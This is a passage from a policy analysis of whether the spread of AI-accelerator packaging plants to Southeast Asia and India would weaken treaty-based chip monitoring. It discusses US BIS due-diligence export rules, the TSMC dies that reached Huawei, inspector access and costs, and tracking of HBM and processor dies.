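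A government that refused could face pressure from its suppliers. Under the draft treaty, members would normally refuse to sell chipmaking equipment or AI chips to countries that did not join. A new packaging plant that needed foreign machines would be vulnerable to this pressure. TSMC's existing plants would be less vulnerable, and much of the world would suffer if they stopped working.

### Hidden plants

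Wasil and colleagues say that hidden manufacturing capacity is the main way to evade factory inspections. A packaging line would be easier to hide than a leading-edge fab because it is cheaper and does not need extreme-ultraviolet machines. It could also occupy part of a factory that openly does ordinary assembly. The IAEA visits nuclear sites during construction to look for hidden rooms and pipes, and Baker and colleagues suggest similar checks for data centres. Inspectors could do the same at new packaging plants, but those checks would not reveal plants they didn't know about.

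A secret packaging line would need experienced engineers, and any of them could report it. Baker and colleagues recommend protecting and rewarding whistleblowers, but they consider the method's reliability uncertain because it depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

The supply of parts is a better check. A hidden plant the size of the one in the example would need 128,000 HBM stacks a month. If inspectors counted the memory as it left the three main makers' factories, that many missing stacks would be hard to explain. This check would be much weaker if China's own chip industry could supply both the dies and the memory, because one government would then control every stage that inspectors wanted to compare.

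## A US export rule that already relies on packaging companies

The US government already relies on packaging companies to help it tell AI chips from other chips, though no treaty yet puts inspectors in packaging plants. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs most US export controls, introduced this approach in a 2025 rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*. BIS now presumes that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip unless a company it trusts vouches that it isn't. A packaging company can do this by attesting that the finished package contains too few transistors to be one.

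### The dies that reached Huawei

BIS issued the rule in January 2025, three months after a large evasion of earlier rules came to light. Since 2020, American rules had in effect barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei. In October 2024, TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B accelerator and found a processor die made by TSMC. Reuters reported that TSMC had stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, because a die Sophgo had ordered matched the one in the Ascend. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei. The US government put Sophgo under export restrictions in January 2025.

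Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote in March 2025 that Huawei had obtained more than 2 million of the dies. Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, told Reuters that TSMC had made almost 3 million that matched Sophgo's design. The Ascend 910B uses one die and the newer 910C uses two, so these estimates imply enough dies for 1 million to 3 million accelerators, before any losses in packaging.

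At about 60 large dies per wafer, TSMC would have made 33,000 to 50,000 wafers for this customer. It probably knew exactly how many it had shipped, but it apparently didn't know who would use the dies or what they would be packaged with.

Inspectors at packaging plants outside China would have missed these dies, because Chinese companies packaged them with memory in China. The accounts at TSMC's packaging plants would have balanced, since the dies never arrived there. To find them, inspectors would have needed the fab's shipping records, which would have shown millions of large dies going to a customer whose packaging nobody monitored. Memory sales were another clue, because Huawei needed four HBM stacks per die, or 8 million to 12 million in total, more than the 7 million that Samsung is thought to have shipped to China in December 2024.

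BIS described this weakness in the rule's preamble without naming TSMC or Huawei. A customer could order a die with slightly too few transistors to arouse suspicion, then pay an OSAT to build it into a more powerful package. The foundry's contract might forbid it to study the customer's design, and even if it could, performance is hard to judge from a design file. BIS had earlier told foundries to be suspicious of products with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors, but it had since found that chips with fewer transistors could exceed its performance limits.

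### Who has to vouch for a chip

The rule covers logic chips made with 16/14-nanometre or newer processes, including the main processors in recent phones and computers. When a foundry or an OSAT wants to export one of these chips, or transfer it within a foreign country, BIS presumes it is a restricted chip for data centres. The company must then follow the licensing rules for such chips unless it overcomes the presumption in one of three ways.

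One way is to get a datasheet or similar statement from the chip's designer showing that the chip is below the performance limits. The main limit is a "total processing performance" of 4,800. This score is the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second would reach the limit. Nvidia's H100 scores about 16,000, judging by a comparison in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A lower limit applies to chips with high performance for their size.

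BIS accepts such statements only from approved or authorised designers. It began with a list of 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD and Apple. An authorised designer has its headquarters in Taiwan or in one of a group of countries that are mostly US allies, and has no parent company in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. It must also give information to the foundry, which passes it on to BIS.

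The designer's statement matters most for server processors, which can have many transistors without being AI chips. AMD can vouch for the processors that Tongfu packages in Penang, even though Tongfu's Chinese ownership prevents BIS from approving the company.

If the designer cannot vouch for the chip, the packager may be able to. A foundry that packages its own dies outside Macau and the embargoed countries can attest that the finished package has fewer transistors than a set threshold, and so can an approved OSAT that does the packaging. The threshold depends on the year of export and on whether the package contains HBM.

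| Year of export | Transistor limit with HBM | Transistor limit without HBM |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 and 2026 | 30 billion | 30 billion |
| 2027 | 30 billion | 35 billion |
| 2028 | 30 billion | Unclear; probably 35 billion |
| 2029 onwards | 30 billion | 40 billion |

The absence of HBM therefore did not change the threshold in 2026. The threshold for 2028 is unclear because the rule sets 35 billion for exports "completed in 2027" and 40 billion from 2029. Under another paragraph, companies must presume that packages below the threshold are restricted, which is the reverse of the explanation in the preamble. The Bureau of Industry and Security published a correction in February 2025 that fixed a licensing table but repeated both passages. Inspectors under a treaty would need clearer definitions, because a government accused of cheating would look for mistakes like these.

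A company estimates the number of transistors by multiplying the area of each advanced logic die in the package by the most transistors the manufacturing process can fit in a square millimetre, then adding the results. Suppose a process can fit 100 million per square millimetre. A 250-square-millimetre die would count as 25 billion transistors, which is below the limit, but a package with two of them would count as 50 billion, which is above it. The foundry might see only one die, while the packager would see both. In close cases, a company can instead use design software to count the transistors in the chip's design file.

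The packager needs to know which process made the die, so its attestation depends partly on the foundry. The foundry relies on the attestation when it exports the die. The rule does not require the packager to send the attestation to BIS.

### Companies approved without a list of plants

BIS started with 24 approved OSATs. It looked for companies that were already packaging or testing advanced logic chips and had no parent in Macau or an embargoed country, then vetted them using public and government information. *Supplement No. 7 to Part 740* (2025) listed the same 24 in June 2025. They include TSMC, Intel and Samsung as well as OSATs such as ASE, Amkor and Powertech.

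A company that wants to join the list emails BIS a request with the addresses of all its sites, details of its owners and any military ties, and a list of the advanced chips it expects to handle. It must also agree to site inspections by US officials and explain how it will keep records. A committee of several US agencies reviews the company's export record, its ability to prevent diversion, and its home country's export controls. BIS can later suspend or remove the company.

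Approval belongs to the company, not to a particular plant. Several of the listed companies have plants in Southeast Asia:

| Approved company | Relevant sites |
|---|---|
| Intel | Packaging and testing in Malaysia and Vietnam |
| ASE | Packaging and testing in Penang |
| Amkor | Packaging and testing in Bac Ninh |
| KESM | Burn-in and testing in Malaysia |
| Samsung | Testing plant planned in Thai Nguyen |
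| GlobalFoundries and UMC | Wafer fabs in Singapore |

None of the companies behind India's main packaging plants was on the OSAT list in June 2025. Micron was on the designers' list, which lets it vouch for its own designs but not for chips it might package for other companies.

Company-wide approval spares BIS from having to approve each new plant that an approved OSAT opens, but BIS may then be trusting a plant that none of its officials has visited. It is also unclear whether a parent's approval covers subsidiaries that the list does not name, such as ASE's SPIL. The ban on packaging in embargoed countries applies to foundries that vouch for their own packages but not to approved OSATs, so an attestation from Amkor's plant in Shanghai would count under a literal reading of the rule.

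### What was in force in late 2026

The due diligence rule stayed in effect under the Trump administration, according to *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), a review by the law firm Miller & Chevalier. In May 2025 the administration said it would not enforce a broader set of AI chip controls that the Biden administration had issued at about the same time as the rule.

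BIS had planned to require authorised designers to apply for approval by 13 April 2026, but *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December. After that, a designer can count as authorised only if it has applied, and only for 180 days from its application. The deadline closes a gap through which a front company in Taiwan or an allied country could qualify without BIS vetting it in advance, if it was willing to lie to the foundry and in its datasheets.

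A much larger change took effect on 19 November 2026, when BIS published an interim rule that mainly restricts Chinese companies' remote use of AI chips in foreign data centres. The rule also limits when foundries and OSATs can overcome the presumption for designers that are neither approved nor authorised. Two law firms describe this limit differently. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the routes that remain depend on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a worldwide licence requirement for certain advanced chips from any such designer.

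On the first account, an approved OSAT could still vouch for some unapproved designers' chips, while on the second its attestation would no longer be enough. The packaging route probably survives in part, because Morrison Foerster's description is more specific and The Vanguard USA also reports that the change concerns designers in particular destinations. Either way, BIS now relies less on packagers' attestations and more on knowing who designed the chip.

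The November rule also requires licences for AI chips sent to Malaysia and Singapore, though many American-owned recipients are exempt. It keeps an exception for companies that manufacture the chips. If the terms of that exception are unchanged, ASE could still receive dies from an approved designer such as Nvidia for packaging in Penang, but a Chinese-owned plant could not. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027. It could revise the rule afterwards.

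### What BIS can count

Foundries, not packagers, do the regular reporting. Every quarter, a foundry must give BIS the product names and quantities of the chips it sold to each authorised designer, if those chips are restricted or presumed to be. The foundry also completes a form about the customer, with questions such as whether the customer lacks a website, orders more chips than a company of its size should need, or pays above the market price.

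These reports leave out approved designers. The original list of those designers included Nvidia, Google's parent Alphabet, AMD and Amazon, which together used most of TSMC's CoWoS capacity in 2025. BIS may learn about their chips from licence applications and other export records, but it could not get a worldwide total of accelerators from the quarterly reports.

The packagers' attestations would not fill the gap, because they cover chips too small to be restricted. An OSAT that packages 16,000 B200s has nothing to attest under the transistor test, since each B200 is far above the threshold. Material accounting would need records of those large packages.

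Still, the presumption would help a treaty's inspectors. Sophgo is based in China, so it could not have been an approved or authorised designer, and no approved company packaged the dies. Under the 2025 rule, TSMC would have needed a licence to ship them even without proof that they were for Huawei. Inspectors could likewise treat every large die that leaves a fab for an unmonitored packaging plant as a missing accelerator until its owner shows otherwise.

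The rule also shows that packaging companies in several countries will accept some responsibility for identifying chips, though they do so under pressure from one government. The United States claims authority over many foreign-made chips because their makers use American technology, and a company that ignored BIS could lose access to that technology. BIS has much less influence over a Chinese foundry that sells to a Chinese packager. The rule also gives China no right to inspect American companies' records or plants, a right it would presumably demand in a treaty.

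### Compliance and enforcement

There is little public evidence of how well companies comply. Foundries send their quarterly reports to BIS, and the rule sets no schedule for visiting approved OSATs. BIS estimated that the rule would add 1,704 submissions and 385 hours of work, or about 14 minutes per submission.

Miller & Chevalier's review, which covers January 2025 to June 2026, describes no enforcement cases brought under the due diligence rule. It also doesn't mention a settlement with TSMC, although Reuters reported in April 2025 that the company could face a penalty of $1 billion or more over the Huawei dies. The review covers only a selection of cases, but it would probably have included a penalty that large.

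The cases it does describe show how self-reporting can fail even when no one intends to deceive. In February 2026, Applied Materials, an American maker of chip equipment, agreed to pay about $252 million over unlicensed exports after moving some assembly and testing to South Korea. According to BIS, the company's compliance staff had used the wrong legal test to decide whether the machines counted as American. An OSAT's staff could make a similar mistake with a transistor count.

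BIS's enforcement budget grew by $44 million in the 2026 financial year, and it has asked for another $215 million, which would more than double the size of its enforcement team. But penalties can take years. The German company Bosch paid about $36 million in June 2026, partly because its compliance team had been unable to cope with a rule introduced in 2020. The threat of a fine years later may make companies more careful, but it would not stop anyone from using diverted chips in the meantime.

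## Whether dispersal would weaken monitoring

Proposals to monitor AI chips rely partly on the fact that few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten think the supply chain is unlikely to disperse in the coming years, but Scher and colleagues warn that the longer governments wait, the more likely supply bottlenecks are to ease, and that it could then be too late to set up reliable monitoring.

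Applied to packaging, their warning becomes an argument with five premises:

1. Packaging plants are a good place to monitor AI chips because there are few of them.
2. Accelerator packaging will spread to many more plants.
3. It will spread before an agreement could be in force.
4. Some of the new plants will be in places where inspectors lack access.
5. Monitoring other stages of production could not make up for the loss.

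If all five premises are true, governments that want to count chips at packaging plants should act quickly or count them somewhere else. But the plans for Southeast Asia and India support some of the premises much better than others.

### Why access matters more than the number of plants

The IAEA monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, according to Scher and colleagues. In 2024 it carried out checks at more than 1,300 sites, including smaller locations. Accelerator packaging is very unlikely to spread to that many sites. TSMC plans to build 18 or 19 fabs and packaging plants, not all of which will package accelerators. Even if they all did, and every line in the fast scenario for Southeast Asia and India opened too, the world would gain about 23 plants. Projects by Amkor and others elsewhere would add a few more.

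The comparison makes packaging look easier to monitor than it is, because nuclear inspectors mostly make short visits. In 2023, IAEA inspectors spent about 14,000 days on site, or 11 days per location, according to Nuclear Engineering International. A packaging plant would need at least ten resident inspectors. If each worked 220 days a year, six or seven plants would use about as much inspector time as the IAEA spent on site worldwide that year.

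Thirty plants would need 300 inspectors. At $300,000 per inspector, they would cost $90 million a year, less than 0.4% of the annual cost of packaging 200,000 wafers a month at TSMC's price. More plants would make monitoring more expensive, but governments could easily afford it.

Lack of access is a bigger problem than cost. The IAEA knows where Iran's declared nuclear facilities are, but it told Iran in January 2026 that without declarations and access it could not rule out that declared material had gone missing (IAEA 2026). If a government closed one large packaging plant to inspectors, they could similarly be unable to account for the AI chips packaged there.

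Concentrated production helps monitoring mainly because fewer parties have to consent. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, makes this point about TSMC, which manufactures about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Another TSMC plant in Taiwan would only add work for inspectors, while the first plant in another country, however small, would require negotiating with a new government.

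New plants could also be easier to inspect than old ones. The IAEA advises on how to design nuclear facilities so that they cost less to inspect. Intel has not yet installed most of its equipment in Penang, so it could still plan for a single exit for finished packages and a secure store for scrap. TSMC would find it harder to rearrange a plant already running at full capacity.

### How far packaging will spread, and how soon

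The 2030 scenarios give Southeast Asia and India very different shares of the world's accelerator packaging, but few plants in any case.

| Scenario for 2030 | Plants in the region | Territories | Companies new to this work | Share of world capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1% |
| Middle | 2 | 1 | 0 | 7% |
| Fast | 4 | 3 | 0 or 1 | 19% |

Inspectors would mostly deal with familiar companies in new countries. Intel, ASE and Amkor would run all the lines in Malaysia and Vietnam, and the only possible newcomer would own a small line in India. In the slow scenario, Arizona and South Korea will probably add more capacity than the region does, but the United States would lead any agreement of the kind Scher and colleagues propose, and South Korea is a US ally.

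Whether packaging spreads before an agreement takes effect depends mostly on how long negotiations take. The United States and the Soviet Union began the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks in 1969 and signed a first treaty, SALT I, in 1972. They negotiated on and off for nine years before signing the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, START I, in 1991, which took effect in 1994.

If negotiations on AI began in 2027 and went as quickly as those for SALT I, governments would sign an agreement in 2030. At the pace of START I, it would take effect in 2039. START I is probably the better guide, because it involved hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt in AI development. They suggest starting with smaller steps, which could come sooner, to build confidence and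 share information.

Even a slow packaging project could be finished before a treaty takes effect. Intel's plant in Penang took five years to reach its first phase, while START I took more than twice as long to go from the first talks to entry into force.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would slow further dispersal. It counts advanced packaging machines as equipment for making AI chips. Any transfer of such equipment, even between two members, would need approval from both the United States and China, which would consider whether the buyer might divert chips or leave the treaty. They could also limit how many AI chips the world makes each year.

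Negotiating these rules could speed up the dispersal that the treaty is meant to control. A government that wanted its own packaging industry would have a reason to buy the machines before the United States and China could block the sale, and it would have time to do so if the talks took years.

### How much a small plant could make

A plant with a small share of world capacity can still make a lot of accelerators. Suppose a plant processes 5,000 interposer wafers a month, or 2.5% of a world total of 200,000. That is 60,000 wafers a year. At 16 packages per wafer, the estimate for Nvidia's B200, it would make 960,000 packages a year.

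A lower figure is more realistic for Nvidia's current mix of products. Dataquest's *TSMC and advanced packaging surge fueled by NVIDIA* reports forecasts of nearly 678,000 CoWoS wafers and more than 7.4 million Nvidia processors in 2026, or about 10.9 processors per wafer. Zuhair's *NVIDIA's CoWoS Demand Is Expected to See a Massive Yearly Rise* attributes the wafer figure to the bank UBS. At 10.9 processors per wafer, the plant would make about 655,000 accelerators a year.

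The true number could be lower. The processor total appears to include Rubin CPX, a variant that may not need CoWoS, and later reports put Nvidia's total for the year at 800,000 to 850,000 wafers. If the processor forecast did not rise with the wafer figure, the plant would make only 520,000 to 555,000 accelerators.

Even so, this would be a serious gap in monitoring. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that about a million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips are unaccounted for. The plant could make another million in about 18 months. One year's output would fill about 41,000 clusters of 16 accelerators, and the draft treaty leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored.

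A much smaller line could still supply a large data centre. The table uses the same 10.9 packages per wafer and TSMC's price of about $10,000 per wafer.

| Accelerators per year | Wafers per month | Share of world capacity | Packaging revenue per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 76 | 0.04% | $9 million |
| 100,000 | 760 | 0.4% | $92 million |
| 655,000 | 5,000 | 2.5% | $600 million |

A monitoring system that covered 99% of the world's packaging capacity could therefore miss a line that made more than 200,000 accelerators a year. Inspectors would have to cover small plants as well as large ones, but this would not be expensive. Ten inspectors at the 5,000-wafer plant would cost about $3 million a year, or less than $5 per accelerator.

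Larger packages will change these figures. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC plans to put 24 stacked compute chiplets and 24 HBM stacks on a 14-reticle interposer before the end of the decade. A wafer would then hold about three packages instead of 16, a drop of about 80%, but the number of HBM stacks per wafer would fall by less than half, from 128 to 72. Counting memory stacks would therefore give inspectors a steadier measure of a plant's output than counting packages.

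### Which governments would let inspectors in

Malaysia matters most because it has nearly all of the region's capacity in every scenario. It is probably used to the idea of foreign inspectors, since 191 states had safeguards agreements in force with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in June 2025. These allow the agency to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use.

Malaysia would also have a strong commercial reason to join, because an accelerator plant in Penang needs processor dies and HBM from abroad. If Malaysia stayed out and the suppliers' governments enforced the draft treaty's limits on sales to non-members, the plant would run out of parts.

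But Malaysia might resent the terms, because the United States and China could use the treaty's governing council to decide how many AI chips Malaysian plants made. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that some governments may see verification as a threat to their security or interference in their domestic affairs. Malaysia could ask for a guaranteed supply of equipment or a seat on the council before letting inspectors in.

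The US government could require Intel and Amkor to keep records of every die and HBM stack that enters their foreign plants and share them with inspectors. It already requires packaging companies that apply for approval under its export rules to accept site inspections. Taiwan could make similar demands of ASE. If a host government delayed a visit, inspectors could at least compare the company's records with those of its suppliers and customers.

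A plant's owner cannot bring inspectors into a country that refuses them entry, and the plant's own records cannot replace an independent count. The owner's main leverage is that it can stop sending parts and engineers. That could persuade a government that wanted to keep the plant, but it would also hurt the owner.

India might accept inspections without joining a treaty. It is outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but lets the IAEA inspect specific nuclear facilities, according to Energy Jobline (2025). A similar agreement could cover the one small accelerator line that India has in the fast scenario, but the agreement would not help inspectors find an undeclared line.

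The United States and China could be harder to monitor than any of the new hosts. World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018* describes how, as recognised nuclear-weapon states, they accept IAEA safeguards only at selected facilities. If they wanted the same privilege for chips, each could leave its most sensitive plants off the list. China's accelerator packaging capacity is probably already between the slow and middle scenarios for Intel's Penang plant in 2028. A Chinese exemption could therefore leave as large a gap as a refusal by Malaysia.

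### Taiwan's unsettled position

Taiwan has most of the world's accelerator packaging, but it may be the hardest place to arrange inspections because it could not easily sign a treaty led by China, which claims it as Chinese territory. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangements. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT but says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and an agreement with the United States and the IAEA allows the agency to inspect its nuclear facilities. Taiwan could make a similar declaration about AI chips and accept both routine inspections and challenge inspections, which another government can request if it suspects a violation.

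The nuclear precedent shows that inspectors can work in Taiwan without anyone settling its legal status. But China is not part of that three-way agreement, and under the draft treaty it would help run the monitoring of chips. China and the United States would jointly appoint the head of the technical body that coordinates monitoring. They would each be able to veto the body's decisions, and both would also carry out their own checks.

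Taiwan would therefore have to accept rules that China had helped to write, even if all the inspectors came from other countries. It might fear that Chinese officials would learn enough about TSMC's plants to copy its methods or damage the plants in a war.

Without Taiwan's agreement, inspectors could cover only about a sixth of the world's accelerator packaging capacity, because Taiwan has about 84% of it in the middle estimate for the end of 2026. By comparison, Southeast Asia and India together have 7% in the middle scenario for 2030.

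Some dispersal could make monitoring more secure. Malaysia has diplomatic relations with both the United States and China, could sign a treaty in its own name, and could admit inspectors from both. If Intel packaged a TSMC die in Penang, inspectors could count the finished accelerator there even if they had no access to Taiwan. The benefit would be small as long as TSMC packaged most accelerators in Taiwan, but monitoring would depend less on a single political agreement.

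### What the makers of memory and logic could reveal

If inspectors could not enter a packaging plant, they could still monitor the parts going into it. The key suppliers are the three main HBM makers and TSMC. Epoch AI uses a range of 85–95% for TSMC's share of the capacity for logic chips made with 5-nanometre and newer processes. Scher and colleagues think only two or three plants run the 5-nanometre process used for most AI chips.

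Inspectors could check where the parts went as well as how many were made. Each HBM maker would report its shipments to each packaging plant, and each monitored plant would report what it received. A delivery to an unlisted plant would immediately be suspicious. A reseller might hide the true destination, but the stacks would still be missing from the monitored plants' accounts. The same check on processor dies would have exposed those TSMC made for Huawei's accelerators, because no monitored plant would have reported receiving them.

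The 5,000-wafer plant's demand for memory would be easier to notice than its demand for logic. To make 655,000 accelerators like the B200 in a year, it would need 5.2 million HBM stacks and 1.3 million processor dies. At Epoch AI's price of $15 per gigabyte, the memory would cost about $1.9 billion, more than 5% of the $35 billion HBM market in 2025. The dies would take 26,000 to 44,000 logic wafers, depending on how many were defective, or about 1% of the advanced wafers made in a year.

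Inspectors could still make only a rough estimate of how many accelerators a plant makes from its supply of parts. The same 5.2 million HBM stacks could go into 655,000 accelerators with eight stacks each, or 1.3 million with four, as in Huawei's Ascend 910B. Inspectors would also lose the serial numbers recorded at the final test, which they could otherwise use to identify the chips in a data centre.

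Other inputs would be less helpful. Sales records from ASML, the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, could reveal a new leading-edge fab but not a new CoWoS line. In August 2026 Jun He, who leads advanced packaging at TSMC, named memory and ABF as bottlenecks for AI chips, according to TrendForce's *TSMC's 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield* (2026). Inspectors could track ABF, an insulating film used in high-end substrates, but ordinary processors use it too.

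Old stocks of HBM could also weaken these checks. Epoch AI could not attribute about 38% of the HBM supply in the last quarter of 2024 to the four chip designers it tracks. That gap is consistent with reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling memory before American restrictions took effect. The 7 million stacks that Samsung is thought to have shipped to China that December would be enough to supply the 5,000-wafer plant for 16 months. Chinese companies have probably used many of them since, but an agreement would still need to begin with an inventory of HBM.

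China's own chip industry is a more lasting problem. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it already produces some notable AI chips. If Chinese companies made enough HBM and processor dies to supply a packaging plant, inspectors would learn nothing about that plant from the records of TSMC and the three large memory makers, and would need access to Chinese fabs and memory plants instead.

Inspectors could also look for finished accelerators in data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. They cite a test in which software examining satellite images found every data centre above that size in its sample and none below it. To avoid detection, the owner of 655,000 accelerators would have to divide them among at least 66 buildings. That would be difficult to keep secret, but a few thousand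 accelerators would be much easier to hide.

### Undeclared packaging plants

A secret plant may be more dangerous than a declared one that refuses inspections, because nobody would know to cut off its supplies. Packaging lines are also easier to copy and hide than leading-edge fabs, and a line that made 100,000 accelerators a year would have the revenue of a modest factory.

Koopmanschap and Barten consider secret fabs for frontier AI chips infeasible today because they would be too large and complex. They expect this to change if dangerous AI systems come to need much less computing power. Their reasoning applies less well to packaging, because a company with experienced engineers could hide a small packaging line now.

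The International Atomic Energy Agency found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared locations in Iran that its inspectors visited in 2019 and 2020. Packaging AI chips would probably leave no such distinctive trace, because ordinary assembly plants also use copper, solder and epoxy. To identify an undeclared packaging plant, inspectors would have to recognise the machines or parts, or rely on someone who worked there.

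Dispersal would make secret plants somewhat harder to find. More engineers would learn the process, and more countries would have legitimate reasons to import HBM. Analysts noticed the HBM going to Malaysia in 2026 because they could think of only one company there that might package that much. If ASE and others also packaged accelerators in Malaysia, an unusual shipment might attract less attention.

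But a secret plant would be useless without processor dies and HBM. An owner who could get them without being noticed could put the plant in China or many other countries, whether or not legitimate packaging had spread to Malaysia. Huawei's supplier obtained millions of dies while nearly all of TSMC's accelerator packaging was still in Taiwan. Controlling the supply of dies and HBM would therefore do more to stop secret packaging than preventing the spread of legitimate plants.

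### What would change the verdict

The argument that dispersal would weaken monitoring does not hold for Southeast Asia and India under present plans. Its premise about timing is plausible, because treaties can take longer to negotiate than packaging plants take to build. But the region will probably have no more than four accelerator plants by 2030, and they will depend on dies and memory that inspectors could count elsewhere. Inspectors could have trouble getting access, though this is a more serious problem in Taiwan and China than in Malaysia.

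A new HBM maker outside the inspectors' reach would do most to change this. Output equal to little more than 5% of the 2025 market would be enough to supply the 5,000-wafer plant. If the maker's government could also provide the processor dies, checks on the existing suppliers would miss the plant. Those checks would also miss accelerators that performed well without HBM, unless inspectors could track their dies.

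A Chinese-owned accelerator line in Malaysia would also be a warning sign, especially if Chinese suppliers provided its parts. Malaysia could let inspectors in, but the United States would have little control over the line unless the line depended on American customers or technology. Tongfu's plant in Penang does not yet pose this problem, because its main customer is AMD and it does not join processors to HBM.

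Chip shortages could also weaken enforcement. If a host government refused to let inspectors into a packaging plant while Nvidia or Google badly needed the plant's capacity, other governments might hesitate to cut off its supplies. They would be more likely to act if they had agreed before the plant opened that parts would go only to plants that accepted inspectors.
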